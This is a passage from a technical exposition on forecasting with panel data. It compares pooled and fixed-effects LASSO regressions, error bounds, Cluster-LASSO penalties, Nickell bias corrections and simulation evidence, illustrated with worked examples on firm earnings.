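Within each firm, advertising is always 1 above or below the firm's average, so its within variance is 1. The products ẍ_it ÿ_it are 1, 1, 0 and 0 for firm A and 0, 0, 1 and 1 for firm B. Their average, 0.5, is the within covariance. The firms' average advertising is 3 below and 3 above the overall average of 5, and their average earnings are 2 below and 2 above the overall average, also 5. The between covariance is therefore 6 and the between variance of advertising is 9. Adding the within and between parts gives a pooled covariance of 6.5 and a pooled variance of 10.

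With one predictor that has not been rescaled, the LASSO slope is the soft-thresholded covariance divided by the variance. With λ = 1, the pooled slope is (6.5 − 1)/10 = 0.55, and the common intercept is 5 − 0.55 × 5 = 2.25. The fixed-effects LASSO drops advertising because the within-firm covariance, 0.5, is less than λ. Its intercepts are then the firms' average earnings, 3 and 7.

Now suppose that firm A raises its advertising to 5 next quarter, while firm B's is at its usual 8.

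| | Pooled LASSO | Fixed-effects LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on advertising | 0.55 | 0 |
| Intercept, firm A | 2.25 | 3 |
| Intercept, firm B | 2.25 | 7 |
| Forecast, firm A (advertising 5) | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Forecast, firm B (advertising 8) | 6.65 | 7.00 |

The two forecasts are close for firm B but far apart for firm A. The pooled slope comes almost entirely from differences between the firms. Advertising of 5 is halfway between their usual levels, so the pooled forecast for A is halfway between their average earnings. The fixed-effects forecast does not depend on the campaign. The unpenalised within-firm slope is 0.5, which would put A's forecast at 4.5, between the other two. We cannot determine from eight observations which forecast is best.

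The pooled LASSO can also drop a predictor that the fixed-effects LASSO keeps. Suppose a firm's earnings rise when it advertises more, but the firms that advertise most have low earnings. If the within covariance is 1.5 and the between covariance is −1.2, the pooled covariance is 0.3. At λ = 1, the pooled LASSO drops advertising and the fixed-effects LASSO keeps it. So a predictor's absence from the pooled model is weak evidence that it has no effect within firms.

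### What shrinkage does to the levels

In the pooled regression, shrinking a slope also shrinks the differences between firms' predicted levels. Without a penalty, the pooled slope in the two-firm example is 0.65, and the forecasts at the firms' usual advertising are 3.05 and 6.95, close to their average earnings. At λ = 1 the forecasts are 3.35 and 6.65, and from λ = 6.5 on they are both 5. The fixed-effects forecasts at usual advertising are 3 and 7 at every λ. A heavy penalty therefore pulls the pooled forecasts towards the average of the whole panel, and the fixed-effects forecasts towards each firm's own average. The best λ will usually differ between the two regressions, so an analyst should tune each one separately.

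In the fixed-effects regression, shrinkage causes errors in the slopes, which carry over to the intercepts. With λ = 0.2 in the same example, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and step 4 gives intercepts of 2.4 for firm A and 4.6 for firm B, compared with 2 and 3 without a penalty. In general, the intercept shifts by x̄_i'(b̃ − β̂), where b̃ is the unpenalised slope vector, so it moves most for firms whose predictors have large averages. Ranking firms by α̂_i after a LASSO can therefore be misleading.

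The forecasts are much less affected, because the error in the intercept offsets the error in the slope. At its usual advertising of 8, firm B's forecast is 4.6 + 0.3 × 8 = 7, the same as without a penalty. At 10 it is 7.6 instead of 8. The errors offset each other only if the intercept and slope come from the same fit. Combining the unpenalised intercept of 3 with the LASSO slope of 0.3 would give firm B a forecast of 5.4 instead of 7 in an ordinary quarter. An analyst who refits the selected slopes by least squares to undo some of the shrinkage also has to recompute the intercepts.

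Scaling also matters, because the effect of the LASSO penalty depends on a predictor's units. Analysts usually give all predictors the same variance, but in a panel this could mean their total variance or their variance within firms. The choice can decide whether the fixed-effects LASSO keeps a predictor. In the 200-firm example with σ_α² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7, advertising has a true effect of 0.2 and a total variance of 1, 70% of which comes from lasting differences between firms. At λ = 0.1, the pooled LASSO keeps advertising and reduces its slope from 0.42 to 0.32. The fixed-effects LASSO drops it, because its within-firm covariance with the outcome is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is below λ. If the analyst rescales advertising after demeaning, the covariance rises to 0.11 and the fixed-effects LASSO just keeps it, with a slope of about 0.02 in the original units.

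Dropping advertising adds 0.2² × 0.3 = 0.012 to the fixed-effects loss, compared with 0.04 for the intercepts at T = 25. One such mistake is tolerable, but several could add as much loss as the intercepts do. Software defaults differ, so they are worth checking. lassopack standardises the predictors by default, while the fitting function in midasml's *Fits sg-LASSO regression* leaves them in their original units unless the user asks otherwise.

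### Monthly and daily predictors as groups

Earnings are quarterly, but many of their predictors arrive monthly or daily. With the last 12 months of a monthly series as predictors, each series needs 12 lag coefficients, and 50 series need 600. Babii and colleagues reduce this number with a method called MIDAS (mixed data sampling), which makes the lag weights follow a smooth curve. With three terms, the curve is

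ω(s) = β_0 + β_1(2s − 1) + β_2(6s² − 6s + 1),

where s runs from 0 for the latest month to nearly 1 for the oldest. If only β_0 is non-zero, all months get the same weight and the predictor is a plain average. With β_0 = 1, β_1 = −1 and β_2 = 0, the weight is 2 − 2s, which declines steadily as the months get older.

The curve is linear in its coefficients, so the analyst can build three columns for each series in advance by multiplying its 12 lags by each polynomial and averaging. This reduces the 600 slopes to 150, and a daily series needs no more coefficients than a monthly one. The three coefficients of a series form a group, so the penalty can drop the whole series or remove single terms to simplify its curve. Babii and colleagues consider sparsity much more plausible for these terms than for single lags, since there is rarely a reason for March's value to matter when February's doesn't.

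The new columns do not change how the intercepts are handled. Building the columns and subtracting firm averages are both linear operations, so they can be done in either order, and the five steps above still apply.

### The Cluster-LASSO

A firm's quarters are rarely independent of each other. Its errors may persist, as may its predictors, and 25 quarters then contain less information than 25 independent observations would. A penalty that ignores this may be too weak to exclude useless predictors. The Cluster-LASSO of Belloni and colleagues starts with the same within transformation but gives each slope its own penalty, 2λφ_j|b_j|. The factor φ_j, called a penalty loading, measures how noisy the estimate of slope j is:

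φ_j² = (1/NT) Σ_i (Σ_t ẍ_itj ε̈_it)²,

where ε̈_it is the demeaned error. For independent observations, one would square each product ẍ_itj ε̈_it and then add up. Here the adding comes first. Suppose that a firm's products in four quarters are all 1. The sum of their squares is 4, but the square of their sum is 16, so persistence has doubled this firm's contribution to the loading's scale. If the products vary in sign, they partly cancel and the contribution is smaller. Ahrens and colleagues describe each firm's sum as a "super-observation", which the method then treats as independent of the other firms' sums.

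The errors are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate the loadings in rounds. In lassopack, the first residuals come from a least-squares regression on the five predictors most correlated with the outcome. The program computes loadings from these residuals, runs the LASSO, and updates the residuals and loadings.

Belloni and colleagues derive λ from theory instead of cross-validation. In the scaling used here, it is

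λ = cΦ⁻¹(1 − q/(2p))/√(NT),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, c is slightly above 1 and q is a small probability. The aim is a penalty that exceeds the noise in all p slopes at once with high probability. With the lassopack defaults, c = 1.1 and q = 0.1/log N, the running example gives λ = 0.055. (The number that lassopack itself reports is larger by a factor of 2NT, because its objective divides the penalty by the sample size.) If the predictors have unit variance within firms, the noise variance is 1 and there is no dependence, every loading is 1, and a lone predictor needs a covariance above 0.055 to enter. Now let the predictor and the errors both have a correlation of 0.8 from one quarter to the next. In a long series the loading is then about 2.1, which raises the threshold to about 0.12.

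*Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) proposes a two-way version of the cluster LASSO to handle dependence across units as well as over time. It is meant for panels in which all units face common shocks that are correlated over time.

Belloni and colleagues designed the Cluster-LASSO to give valid standard errors for one slope of interest after a LASSO has chosen the control variables, not to forecast. Their procedure selects the controls that predict the outcome, then those that predict the variable of interest, and runs least squares with both sets. They use it to estimate the effect of gun ownership on homicide in 195 large US counties from 1980 to 1999, with 978 potential controls. Ownership is measured by the share of suicides committed with a gun. With all the controls included, the estimated effect on gun homicides is practically zero, with a standard error of 0.044.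 With the selected controls it is 0.171, with a standard error of 0.047, so a 10% rise in the ownership measure goes with roughly 1.7% more gun homicides. Estimating this effect doesn't require recovering the 195 county intercepts.

In simulations with 10 periods and strongly persistent data, Belloni and colleagues found that penalty loadings which ignored the dependence let in a few useless variables. These variables were the most correlated with the noise and noticeably biased the estimate of interest. In forecasting, a few extra variables are less of a concern than a penalty that removes useful weak predictors. Ahrens and colleagues accordingly warn that cross-validation may do better than theory-based penalties when prediction is the only goal. The theory also assumes strictly exogenous predictors, which rules out lagged earnings, and its guarantee for predictions covers only the demeaned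 outcome. A forecaster who uses the method still has to carry out steps 4 and 5 and accept the error from estimating the intercepts.

The two goals conflict most clearly in a pooled LASSO. Its residuals contain each firm's departure from the common intercept, so they are correlated within firms even if the errors are not. A permanent characteristic with unit variance and no real connection to earnings will still have a nonzero covariance with earnings across the 200 firms by chance. With σ_α² = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the intercepts contribute 0.1/200 = 0.0005 to the variance of that covariance, and the noise contributes 1/5,000 = 0.0002. A researcher testing whether the characteristic matters should want a penalty large enough to exclude it. But most of the chance covariance comes from the intercepts of these 200 firms, which will be the same next quarter, so keeping the characteristic can improve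 forecasts for them, though not for firms outside the panel.

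## How the guaranteed error grows with the number of series

The LASSO has no simple formula for its expected error like the ones behind the break-even rule. Babii and colleagues instead derived upper bounds on the error of the pooled and fixed-effects regressions. These bounds hold with high probability and depend on the number of firms, quarters and predictors. They are useful for working out whether more firms or more quarters would help, but they are far too loose to predict how accurate either regression will be.

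### The pooled bound

Bounds of this type are called oracle inequalities. The oracle is an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which s of the p predictors matter and runs least squares on those alone, with an error of σ²s/(NT). An oracle inequality limits how much worse the LASSO can do without that knowledge. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, compare the LASSO with the best approximation that uses few predictors, so the true model need not be sparse.

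For light-tailed data, where extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, the pooled bound is a constant times

s log(p)/(NT).

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with unit variance and σ² = 1. A useless predictor still has a chance covariance with the outcome, with a standard deviation of 1/√(NT). The largest of p such covariances is of order √(log(p)/(NT)), and λ has to be about that large to keep the useless predictors out. Soft-thresholding then moves each of the s useful slopes towards zero by λ, which adds λ² per slope to the squared error. The total is sλ², which is of order s log(p)/(NT).

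For 210 firms and 25 quarters, as at the start of the price-earnings exercise, with p = 100 and s = 10, the oracle's error is 10/5,250, or 0.002. The bound without its constant is 0.009. It is larger by a factor of log p because the right predictors have to be found. This factor grows slowly, so with 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the bound would be only 0.013.

### Where the intercepts enter

For the fixed-effects LASSO, the light-tailed bound is a constant times

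max(s, N) log(max(p, N))/(NT).

N now appears in three places. In the first factor it counts the intercepts, which the regression has to estimate along with the s useful slopes. (Penalised intercepts need a different count, covered later.) It is inside the logarithm because the bound has to allow for the unluckiest of N firms as well as the most misleading of p predictors. And it is still in the denominator, because the slopes draw on all NT observations. Once N exceeds s, the first and last of these cancel, leaving

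log(max(p, N))/T.

| Panel | Pooled bound | Fixed-effects bound |
|---|---|---|
| 210 firms, 25 quarters | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 420 firms, 25 quarters | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 210 firms, 50 quarters | 0.004 | 0.11 |

Doubling the number of firms halves the pooled bound and slightly raises the fixed-effects one. Only a longer history lowers both.

The figure of 0.21 greatly overstates the loss. With σ² = 1, estimating the intercepts adds exactly σ²/T = 0.04 to the average MSFE, and the slopes should add something closer to the pooled figure. The bound is log(210) ≈ 5.3 times the exact intercept term because the proof in effect applies the largest error among all the firms' averages to every firm. With 210 normally distributed averages, the largest squared error is typically about nine times the mean, but only the mean affects the MSFE averaged over firms.

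*Oracle Inequalities for High-Dimensional Panel Data Models* (2013) introduced the first panel LASSO with oracle inequalities for a fixed-effects model. In *Uniform Inference in High-Dimensional Dynamic Panel Data Models*, Kock and Tang (2015) avoid mixing the slopes and fixed effects by deriving separate inequalities for each. Their confidence bands also narrow at different rates for the slopes and the fixed effects.

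There is a more basic problem with the 0.21. The theorem of Babii and colleagues holds with a probability of 1 minus a remainder, and when N exceeds s, part of that remainder is proportional to

p max(p, N) exp(−cT/N),

where c is an unspecified positive constant. For this to vanish, T has to grow faster than N. With 210 firms and 25 quarters the exponent is only −0.12c, so the expression is above 1 unless c is larger than about 84. The fixed-effects guarantee is therefore not in force for a panel of this shape. The corresponding pooled term has an exponent of −52.5c and is negligible at c = 1.

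The scaling does show up in small panels. For *Panel Data Nowcasting*, Babii and colleagues simulated data with 6 useful monthly predictors, 24 useless ones and a noise variance of 1. These are the MSFEs of the sparse-group LASSO with λ chosen by cross-validation:

| Regression | 25 units, 50 periods | 75 units, 50 periods | 25 units, 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.191 | 1.157 | 1.168 |
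| Fixed-effects | 1.198 | 1.170 | 1.164 |

The two rows come from different artificial data, the first with a common intercept and the second with intercepts spread between −4 and 4, so they don't show which regression is better. What matters is the movement along each row. Tripling the number of units helped the pooled regression more than doubling the number of periods, and for fixed effects it was the other way round. (With 94 useless predictors, the two gains were about equal for fixed effects.)

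The pooled row also fits 1.14 + 64/(NT) to within 0.003, so part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT). But most of the excess over 1 is in the constant, which more data would not reduce. One possible cause is the smooth curve used for the lag weights, which only approximates the true weights in these simulations.

### Heavy tails and persistence

Earnings and stock returns produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. Babii and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that the products of errors and predictors have q finite moments, with q above 2. The fewer finite moments, the heavier the tails. They also assume that dependence between quarters fades at least as fast as k^(−a), where k is the number of quarters between them. The two numbers combine into a single exponent,

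κ = ((a + 1)q − 1)/(a + q − 1),

which is lower for heavier tails and for slower fading. If dependence fades exponentially, as in a stationary first-order autoregression, κ is approximately q.

The proof relies on a Fuk–Nagaev inequality, a type of bound that *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (2020) had used for single series. Apart from constants, it limits the probability that any of p sums of NT noise terms exceeds u to

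pNTu^(−κ) + p exp(−cu²/(NT)).

The second part covers the ordinary case of many moderate errors adding up. The first part covers a few enormous errors and falls much more slowly as u increases. Since λ has to be large enough for both cases, each regression gets a second possible rate, and the larger of the two applies:

- pooled: s log(p)/(NT) or s p^(2/κ)/(NT)^(2−2/κ);
- fixed-effects, when N exceeds both s and p^(2/κ): log(max(p, N))/T or N^(2/κ)/T^(2−2/κ).

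The last expression follows from the paper's theorem and its choice of λ, but the corollary as printed has an extra factor of N.

Here are the bounds for 210 firms and 25 quarters if q = 4, again without constants:

| How dependence fades | κ | Pooled bound | Fixed-effects bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 4 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| a = 6 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.48 |
| a = 3 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 1.51 |

The fixed-effects bound deteriorates much sooner, because one extreme quarter among a firm's 25 can shift its intercept a long way, whereas one among 5,250 observations hardly moves the pooled slopes. The heavy-tailed term even grows with N, because the bound again reflects the unluckiest firm, and a larger panel is more likely to contain a firm with an extreme quarter. If the errors are independent and have a finite variance, estimating the intercepts adds an average of σ²/T to the MSFE, however heavy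 the tails are. The last column therefore shows a risk to individual firms more than to the average MSFE.

The simulations give only weak evidence that heavy tails affect estimation. When Babii and colleagues replaced normal errors with draws from a Student t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the pooled MSFE in the smallest panel rose from 1.191 to 1.280. Adding 70 useless predictors instead raised it only to 1.204. They conclude that heavy tails hurt forecasts more than extra predictors do. But the increase from heavy tails was almost the same with 75 units (0.088) as with 25 (0.089), and an increase due to estimation error should have shrunk as the panel grew.

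Babii and colleagues suggest excluding or transforming the series with the heaviest tails. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (2025) uses truncation, which caps extreme observations before the model is fitted.

How much a longer panel helps also depends on the assumptions about persistence. Rücker, Vogt and Linton (2026), in *High-Dimensional Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, put no limit on dependence over time. Their bound on the total error in the slopes is close to s/√N if the data have enough finite moments, and it does not improve as T grows. Without a limit on dependence, a firm's errors could be nearly the same every quarter, and 50 quarters might then contain no more information than 25. Rücker and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how general their assumptions are, and expect that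 stricter ones may allow faster rates.

### Why the bounds can't rank the two regressions

It is tempting to compare 0.009 with 0.21 and choose the pooled regression. But the pooled figure leaves out the differences between firms' intercepts. In the full theorem, the bound is

sλ² + approximation error,

and the second term is the average squared gap between the true predictable part of earnings and the best pooled approximation to it. Ignored intercept differences are part of that gap. If σ_α² = 0.1 and the intercepts are unrelated to the predictors, they contribute about 0.1, eleven times the 0.009.

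Even with this correction, the bounds rank the two regressions in the wrong order. The bounds are about 0.11 for pooled and 0.21 for fixed effects, while the exact losses from the intercepts are 0.1 and 0.04. This can easily happen when one upper bound is looser than the other.

The constants also depend on the data. According to *Maximum Regularized Likelihood Estimators* (2017), the usual LASSO bound has the form s log(p)/(w²n), where n is the number of observations and w is a restricted eigenvalue, which is small when some predictors nearly duplicate combinations of others. Halving w quadruples the bound, from 0.009 to 0.035 in the example. In the fixed-effects regression, slow-moving predictors make w smaller because they vary little within firms.

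*Oracle Inequalities for High-dimensional Prediction* (2016) criticises these bounds for resting on assumptions about correlations that nobody can verify in practice. It favours a second type, which holds for any set of predictors and is proportional to

√(log(p)/(NT)) × (|β_1| + … + |β_p|).

Statisticians call this the slow rate because it falls only with the square root of the sample size. With ten slopes of 0.1, this bound is 0.030, which is worse than 0.009 but slightly better than 0.035. So the "fast" bound is better only if the predictors are not too strongly correlated.

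Both theorems of Babii and colleagues also concern the fitted values in the estimation sample. To apply them to next quarter's forecasts, a forecaster must further assume that next quarter's predictors resemble past ones.

### Common shocks and the factor-augmented LASSO

The bounds so far treat firms as independent in both their predictors and their errors, an assumption that recessions violate. Babii and colleagues list macroeconomic series among the predictors their model can include, but an interest rate shared by all firms also violates the assumption, unless one treats its path as fixed.

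The violation matters most for the slopes on such shared predictors. Suppose again that the noise variance is 1 and half of it is common to all firms. The estimated slope on a standardised interest rate then has a variance of about 0.5/25 = 0.02 from the common half and 0.5/5,250 = 0.0001 from the rest. Adding firms would reduce only the second part. The error from this one slope is more than twice the pooled bound of 0.009, which is supposed to cover all ten slopes.

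Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions*, deal with common shocks by adding latent factors, which are unobserved variables that move many predictors together. The model is

y_i,t+1 = q_it'δ + f_it'γ + a_it + ε_i,t+1.

The vector q_it contains a 1 for the common intercept followed by the observed predictors, f_it contains the factors, and a_it is whatever the model misses. The analyst first estimates the factors by principal components, the few weighted averages that best reproduce the predictors' joint movements, and then runs a sparse-group LASSO that penalises δ, including the common intercept, but not γ. A recession that moves hundreds of predictors can thus enter the model through one or two factors, and the analyst uses the LASSO to find the few predictors that matter beyond them.

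The new bound also makes better use of the groups. If m of K groups matter and the m largest groups contain d coefficients in total, its rate is

[m log(eK/m) + s log(ed/s)]/(NT),

where e is 2.718. The first term is the cost of finding the right groups, and the second is the cost of finding the right coefficients inside them. Suppose that the 100 predictors form 25 groups of four and that the ten useful ones are in three groups. The rate is then 0.004, about half the earlier 0.009.

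Achieving the saving requires many predictors, because estimating the factors adds an error of order 1/p_x, where p_x is the number of predictors used to extract them. With 100 predictors that is 0.01, more than the entire 0.004, so the sharper rate requires at least a few hundred. The theorem also assumes light-tailed errors, although Babii and colleagues note that capping extreme values or using a more robust loss function could relax this assumption.

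Unusually, the 2026 theorem includes explicit constants. For the example with σ² = 1, uncorrelated predictors and a probability of 95%, the main term of the bound on excess error is about 3.1, or about three times the noise variance. The paper contains no simulations or application, so how well the method forecasts in practice is still unknown.

It is also a pooled method and does not freely estimate an intercept for each firm. The factors can differ across firms, so they may capture some lasting differences in level, but only those that show up in the predictors. The rest goes into a_it, and the sharper rate holds only if a_it is very small. If the factors captured half of an intercept variance of 0.1, the remaining 0.05 would still exceed the 0.04 that estimating separate intercepts adds to the error at T = 25.

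## When past outcomes are among the predictors

Last quarter's earnings are often the best single predictor of next quarter's, because most economic series change slowly. Forecasters therefore include lagged outcomes almost by default. In their US consumer-price application, for example, Pesaran and colleagues use each category's inflation one, two and twelve months earlier. But unlike a predictor such as advertising, a lagged outcome contains the firm's own intercept. This makes a common intercept less harmful and biases the slopes of a fixed-effects regression.

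The simplest case is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which the only predictor is the outcome's own previous value:

y_it = α_i + βy_i,t−1 + ε_it.

When β is between −1 and 1, each firm's outcomes fluctuate around a long-run level of α_i/(1 − β). The examples below use β = 0.5, σ² = 1 and σ_α² = 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### The lag as a guide to the intercept

If a firm's intercept is 0.3 above average, its outcomes are 0.6 above average in the long run. A high outcome last quarter is therefore evidence of a high intercept, and the pooled regression uses that evidence by raising the slope on the lag. The covariance between the intercept and the lag is

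σ_α²/(1 − β) = 0.2,

and the variance of the lag across all firms and quarters is

σ_α²/(1 − β)² + σ²/(1 − β²) = 0.40 + 1.33 = 1.73.

In a large panel the pooled slope therefore tends to 0.5 + 0.2/1.73, or about 0.62. The lag explains 0.2²/1.73 = 0.023 of the intercept variance, which leaves an excess MSFE of 0.077 instead of 0.1. In general, the pooled loss is

σ² / [σ²/σ_α² + (1 + β)/(1 − β)].

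If the fixed-effects forecast lost only σ²/T, the expression in square brackets would be the break-even length. That length is 13 periods here, 10 when there is no lag, and 19 if β = 0.8.

The formula also implies that the pooled loss can't exceed σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 0.33 for β = 0.5 and 0.11 for β = 0.8. As the intercepts spread further apart, the pooled slope approaches 1 and the forecast approaches last quarter's outcome, which is near the right level for every firm. So when the series are very persistent, even large differences between intercepts do limited harm to a pooled forecast.

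More lags reduce the pooled loss further, even if the true model has only one. Each extra lag adds 1 to the expression in square brackets, so four lags reduce the loss to 1/16, or 0.063. With several lags, the pooled regression in effect averages a firm's recent past, which is also how a separate intercept works. But each lag adds one parameter for the whole panel rather than one per firm.

This may explain a result in the simulations of Pesaran and colleagues that the simple rule would not predict. In one design only the intercepts differ, with a variance of at least 0.5 against an average noise variance of 1, so by the rule separate intercepts should improve forecasts after about two periods. Yet at T = 20 the pooled forecasts, which included a lag, still had a 6% lower MSFE than the fixed-effects ones when the predictors were at their usual values, and a 1% lower MSFE when they were a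 standard deviation away. At T = 50 the two methods were level when the predictors were at their usual values, and fixed effects had a 7% lower MSFE when they were a standard deviation away.

### Nickell bias

The within transformation causes a problem when the predictor is a lagged outcome. A lucky quarter raises a firm's average error and, through the next quarter's predictor, its average lagged outcome. Subtracting both averages leaves a negative covariance between the demeaned lag and the demeaned error, of roughly −σ²/[T(1 − β)]. Dividing by the lag's variance within firms, roughly σ²/(1 − β²), gives a bias in the slope of about

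−(1 + β)/T.

Econometricians call this Nickell bias. As *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) recounts, Nickell derived an explicit formula in 1981, assuming that all the other predictors were strictly exogenous. These are the values for a panel with many firms:

| T | Approximate bias | Exact fixed-effects slope (true value 0.5) | Excess MSFE with the true slope | Excess MSFE with the biased slope |
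|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.338 | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| 25 | −0.06 | 0.438 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 50 | −0.03 | 0.469 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Adding firms shrinks the standard error of the slope but not its bias. *xtlp* (2026), a guide to a Stata command for panel regressions, therefore warns that conventional tests reject true hypotheses far too often. With 200 firms and 25 quarters, the bias of −0.062 is about five times the standard error.

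Leaving out the lag doesn't solve the problem. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that the bias can arise without a lagged outcome among the predictors, in regressions that predict an outcome several periods ahead from weakly exogenous variables. According to *Nickell Meets Stambaugh* (2024), panel predictive regressions also have this bias. Dropping the lag also discards useful information. At T = 10, using each firm's own average as the forecast would raise the excess MSFE from 0.124 to 0.41.

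A LASSO penalty on the lag worsens forecasts from a fixed-effects regression because it lowers a slope that is already biased downward. With T = 25 and λ = 0.05, the slope falls from 0.438 to 0.395 and the excess MSFE rises from 0.045 to 0.054. Leaving the first lag unpenalised avoids this further shrinkage.

### Why the forecast suffers less than the slope

The estimated intercept offsets the error in the slope when the predictor is near its usual value for the firm, as it does the effect of the LASSO's shrinkage.

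In Pesaran and colleagues' general expression for the fixed-effects forecast error, the slope's error is multiplied by the distance of the predictor from the firm's own average. The bias therefore distorts forecasts most after unusual quarters. For example, if a firm's outcomes fluctuate around 6 and last quarter's was 8, the forecast should be 7, but the slope of 0.338 from T = 10 gives 6.68. The low slope makes the forecast return to the firm's average too quickly.

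At T = 25, a bias large enough to invalidate a confidence interval raises the total MSFE by only 0.4%. The effect is larger in more persistent series. With β = 0.9, the bias adds 0.016 to the MSFE at T = 25, or about 1.5%.

Even so, with β = 0.5 the bias raises the break-even length again, from 13 periods to about 15.

### Do the corrections improve forecasts?

Even a perfect correction of the slope would leave the loss of σ²/T from estimating the intercepts. At T = 10, it would reduce the fixed-effects loss from 0.124 to 0.100, which is still above the pooled loss of 0.077. In this example, a correction changes which regression is better only when T is between about 13 and 15 periods. At other lengths, the correction matters only to a forecaster who has already chosen fixed effects.

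**Bias-corrected least squares.** Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy (2020), whose paper is also called *Panel Data Nowcasting*, estimate the bias from a formula and add it back. They point out that the LASSO work of Babii and colleagues does not address Nickell bias. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the fixed-effects regression for the outcome.
2. Fit a system of regressions for the outcome and the predictors together, to estimate how a shock to the outcome affects later predictors.
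3. Calculate the bias from these estimates and subtract it from the slopes.
4. Recompute each intercept from the firm's averages and the corrected slopes, then forecast.

For an AR(1), step 3 adds about (1 + β̂)/T to the estimated slope. At T = 10, this raises the slope from 0.338 to 0.472, which removes nearly all of the avoidable loss. Fosten and Greenaway-McGrevy stress that, unlike many instrument-based methods, the correction does not increase the estimator's variance in large samples.

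They tested the correction on GDP growth in the 50 US states, with monthly employment as the predictor. When the estimation sample grew over time, the corrected regressions had MSFEs 2.7% to 9.5% lower than the uncorrected ones. But the two versions also chose their number of lags by different criteria, so the correction may not account for the whole gain. For the longest-range forecasts, the gain was larger with an initial window of 32 quarters (9.5%) than with 16 (about 5%), although Nickell bias should matter more in the shorter window. With a rolling window of 16 quarters, the corrected version's longest-range forecasts were 3% worse.

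**The half-panel jackknife.** This method needs no formula. The analyst estimates the slope from the full history and from each half of it, then computes

2 × (full-sample slope) − (average of the two half-sample slopes).

The bias is roughly proportional to 1/T, so it is about twice as large in the half-samples, and the subtraction cancels most of it. At T = 10 in the example, the half-sample slopes average 0.169 and the jackknife estimate is 0.507. The resulting forecast loss is about 0.10, as with the formula.

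The jackknife adds noise. In simulations of probit models, which predict yes-or-no outcomes, *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013) found that formula-based corrections did better than the jackknife, possibly because the jackknife estimates the bias from half-samples. With 200 firms, the extra noise hardly matters for forecasts. At T = 10, even doubling the variance of the slope would add only about 0.0005 to the MSFE. But published tests mostly concern estimates rather than forecasts. *xtlp* recommends the jackknife because it gives accurate confidence intervals, and Pesaran and colleagues use it only to help set the weights when they combine forecasts.

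**Instrument-based estimators.** The Anderson–Hsiao estimator subtracts the previous period's equation to remove the intercept:

y_it − y_i,t−1 = β(y_i,t−1 − y_i,t−2) + ε_it − ε_i,t−1.

The predictor and the error now both contain ε_i,t−1, so least squares would still be biased. The estimator therefore uses only the part of the predictor explained by an older outcome, such as y_i,t−2, which is called an instrument. The Arellano–Bond estimator uses all the available older values as instruments. Their number grows with T², and with so many, the method overfits and becomes biased again, by an amount of order T/N.

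In *Arellano-Bond LASSO Estimator for Dynamic Linear Panel Models*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues (2024) use the LASSO to choose among the instruments. They first remove the intercepts by subtracting from each value the average of later periods. Then, for each period, they run a LASSO of the transformed predictors on all past values of the predictors and use the fitted values as instruments. In their application to school openings and the spread of COVID-19 in 2,510 US counties over 32 weeks, the ordinary Arellano–Bond estimator would have had 3,375 instruments.

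Their aim is accurate slopes and confidence intervals, not forecasts. A forecaster could use the slopes, but would still have to recover the intercepts.

### A direct comparison in dynamic panels

Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero (2026), in *Machine Learning and Shrinkage in Dynamic Panel Forecasting*, compared how well many of these methods forecast. They simulated panels of 20 or 100 units with one lagged outcome and strictly exogenous predictors. The lag coefficient was 0.2 or 0.8, and the noise and intercept variances were both 1. They fitted each model to the first 80% of the periods and forecast the rest one step ahead, repeating each design 1,000 times.

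Their LASSO, ridge and elastic net penalise only the intercepts, not the slopes. (Ridge penalises squared coefficients, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties.) Empirical Bayes instead shrinks the fixed-effects intercepts by an amount estimated from the panel. These are the MSFEs for 100 units when no intercept is exactly zero:

| Lag coefficient | Periods used for fitting | Pooled | Fixed-effects | Empirical Bayes | LASSO | Anderson–Hsiao |
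|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.737 | 1.294 | 1.236 | 1.711 | 2.021 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.756 | 1.142 | 1.130 | 1.274 | 2.008 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1.794 | 1.065 | 1.063 | 1.137 | 1.997 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 1.838 | 1.046 | 1.044 | 1.108 | 2.004 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.159 | 1.295 | 1.300 | 1.155 | 4.056 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.149 | 1.195 | 1.197 | 1.147 | 2.836 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1.135 | 1.098 | 1.099 | 1.121 | 2.026 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1.140 | 1.065 | 1.064 | 1.113 | 2.004 |

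The AR(1) formula predicts well whether pooling or fixed effects will forecast better. It leaves out the extra predictors and Nickell bias, and gives a break-even length of 2.5 periods for a lag coefficient of 0.2 and 10 periods for 0.8. In the simulations, fixed effects beat pooling at every length when the coefficient was 0.2, but only from 16 periods on when it was 0.8. With a true coefficient of 0.8, the pooled estimate was also close to the 0.98 that the formula predicts.

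Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero conclude that LASSO, ridge and elastic net do best when persistence is high. In these results, that is true only for the two shortest panels, where they beat the pooled regression by less than 0.01. With four periods, the LASSO's average lag coefficient was almost identical to the pooled one, so the penalty had evidently removed nearly all the differences between intercepts. The penalised methods improve when most of the true intercepts are zero, but pooling does too, and it comes close to the best methods once about 80% of the intercepts are zero.

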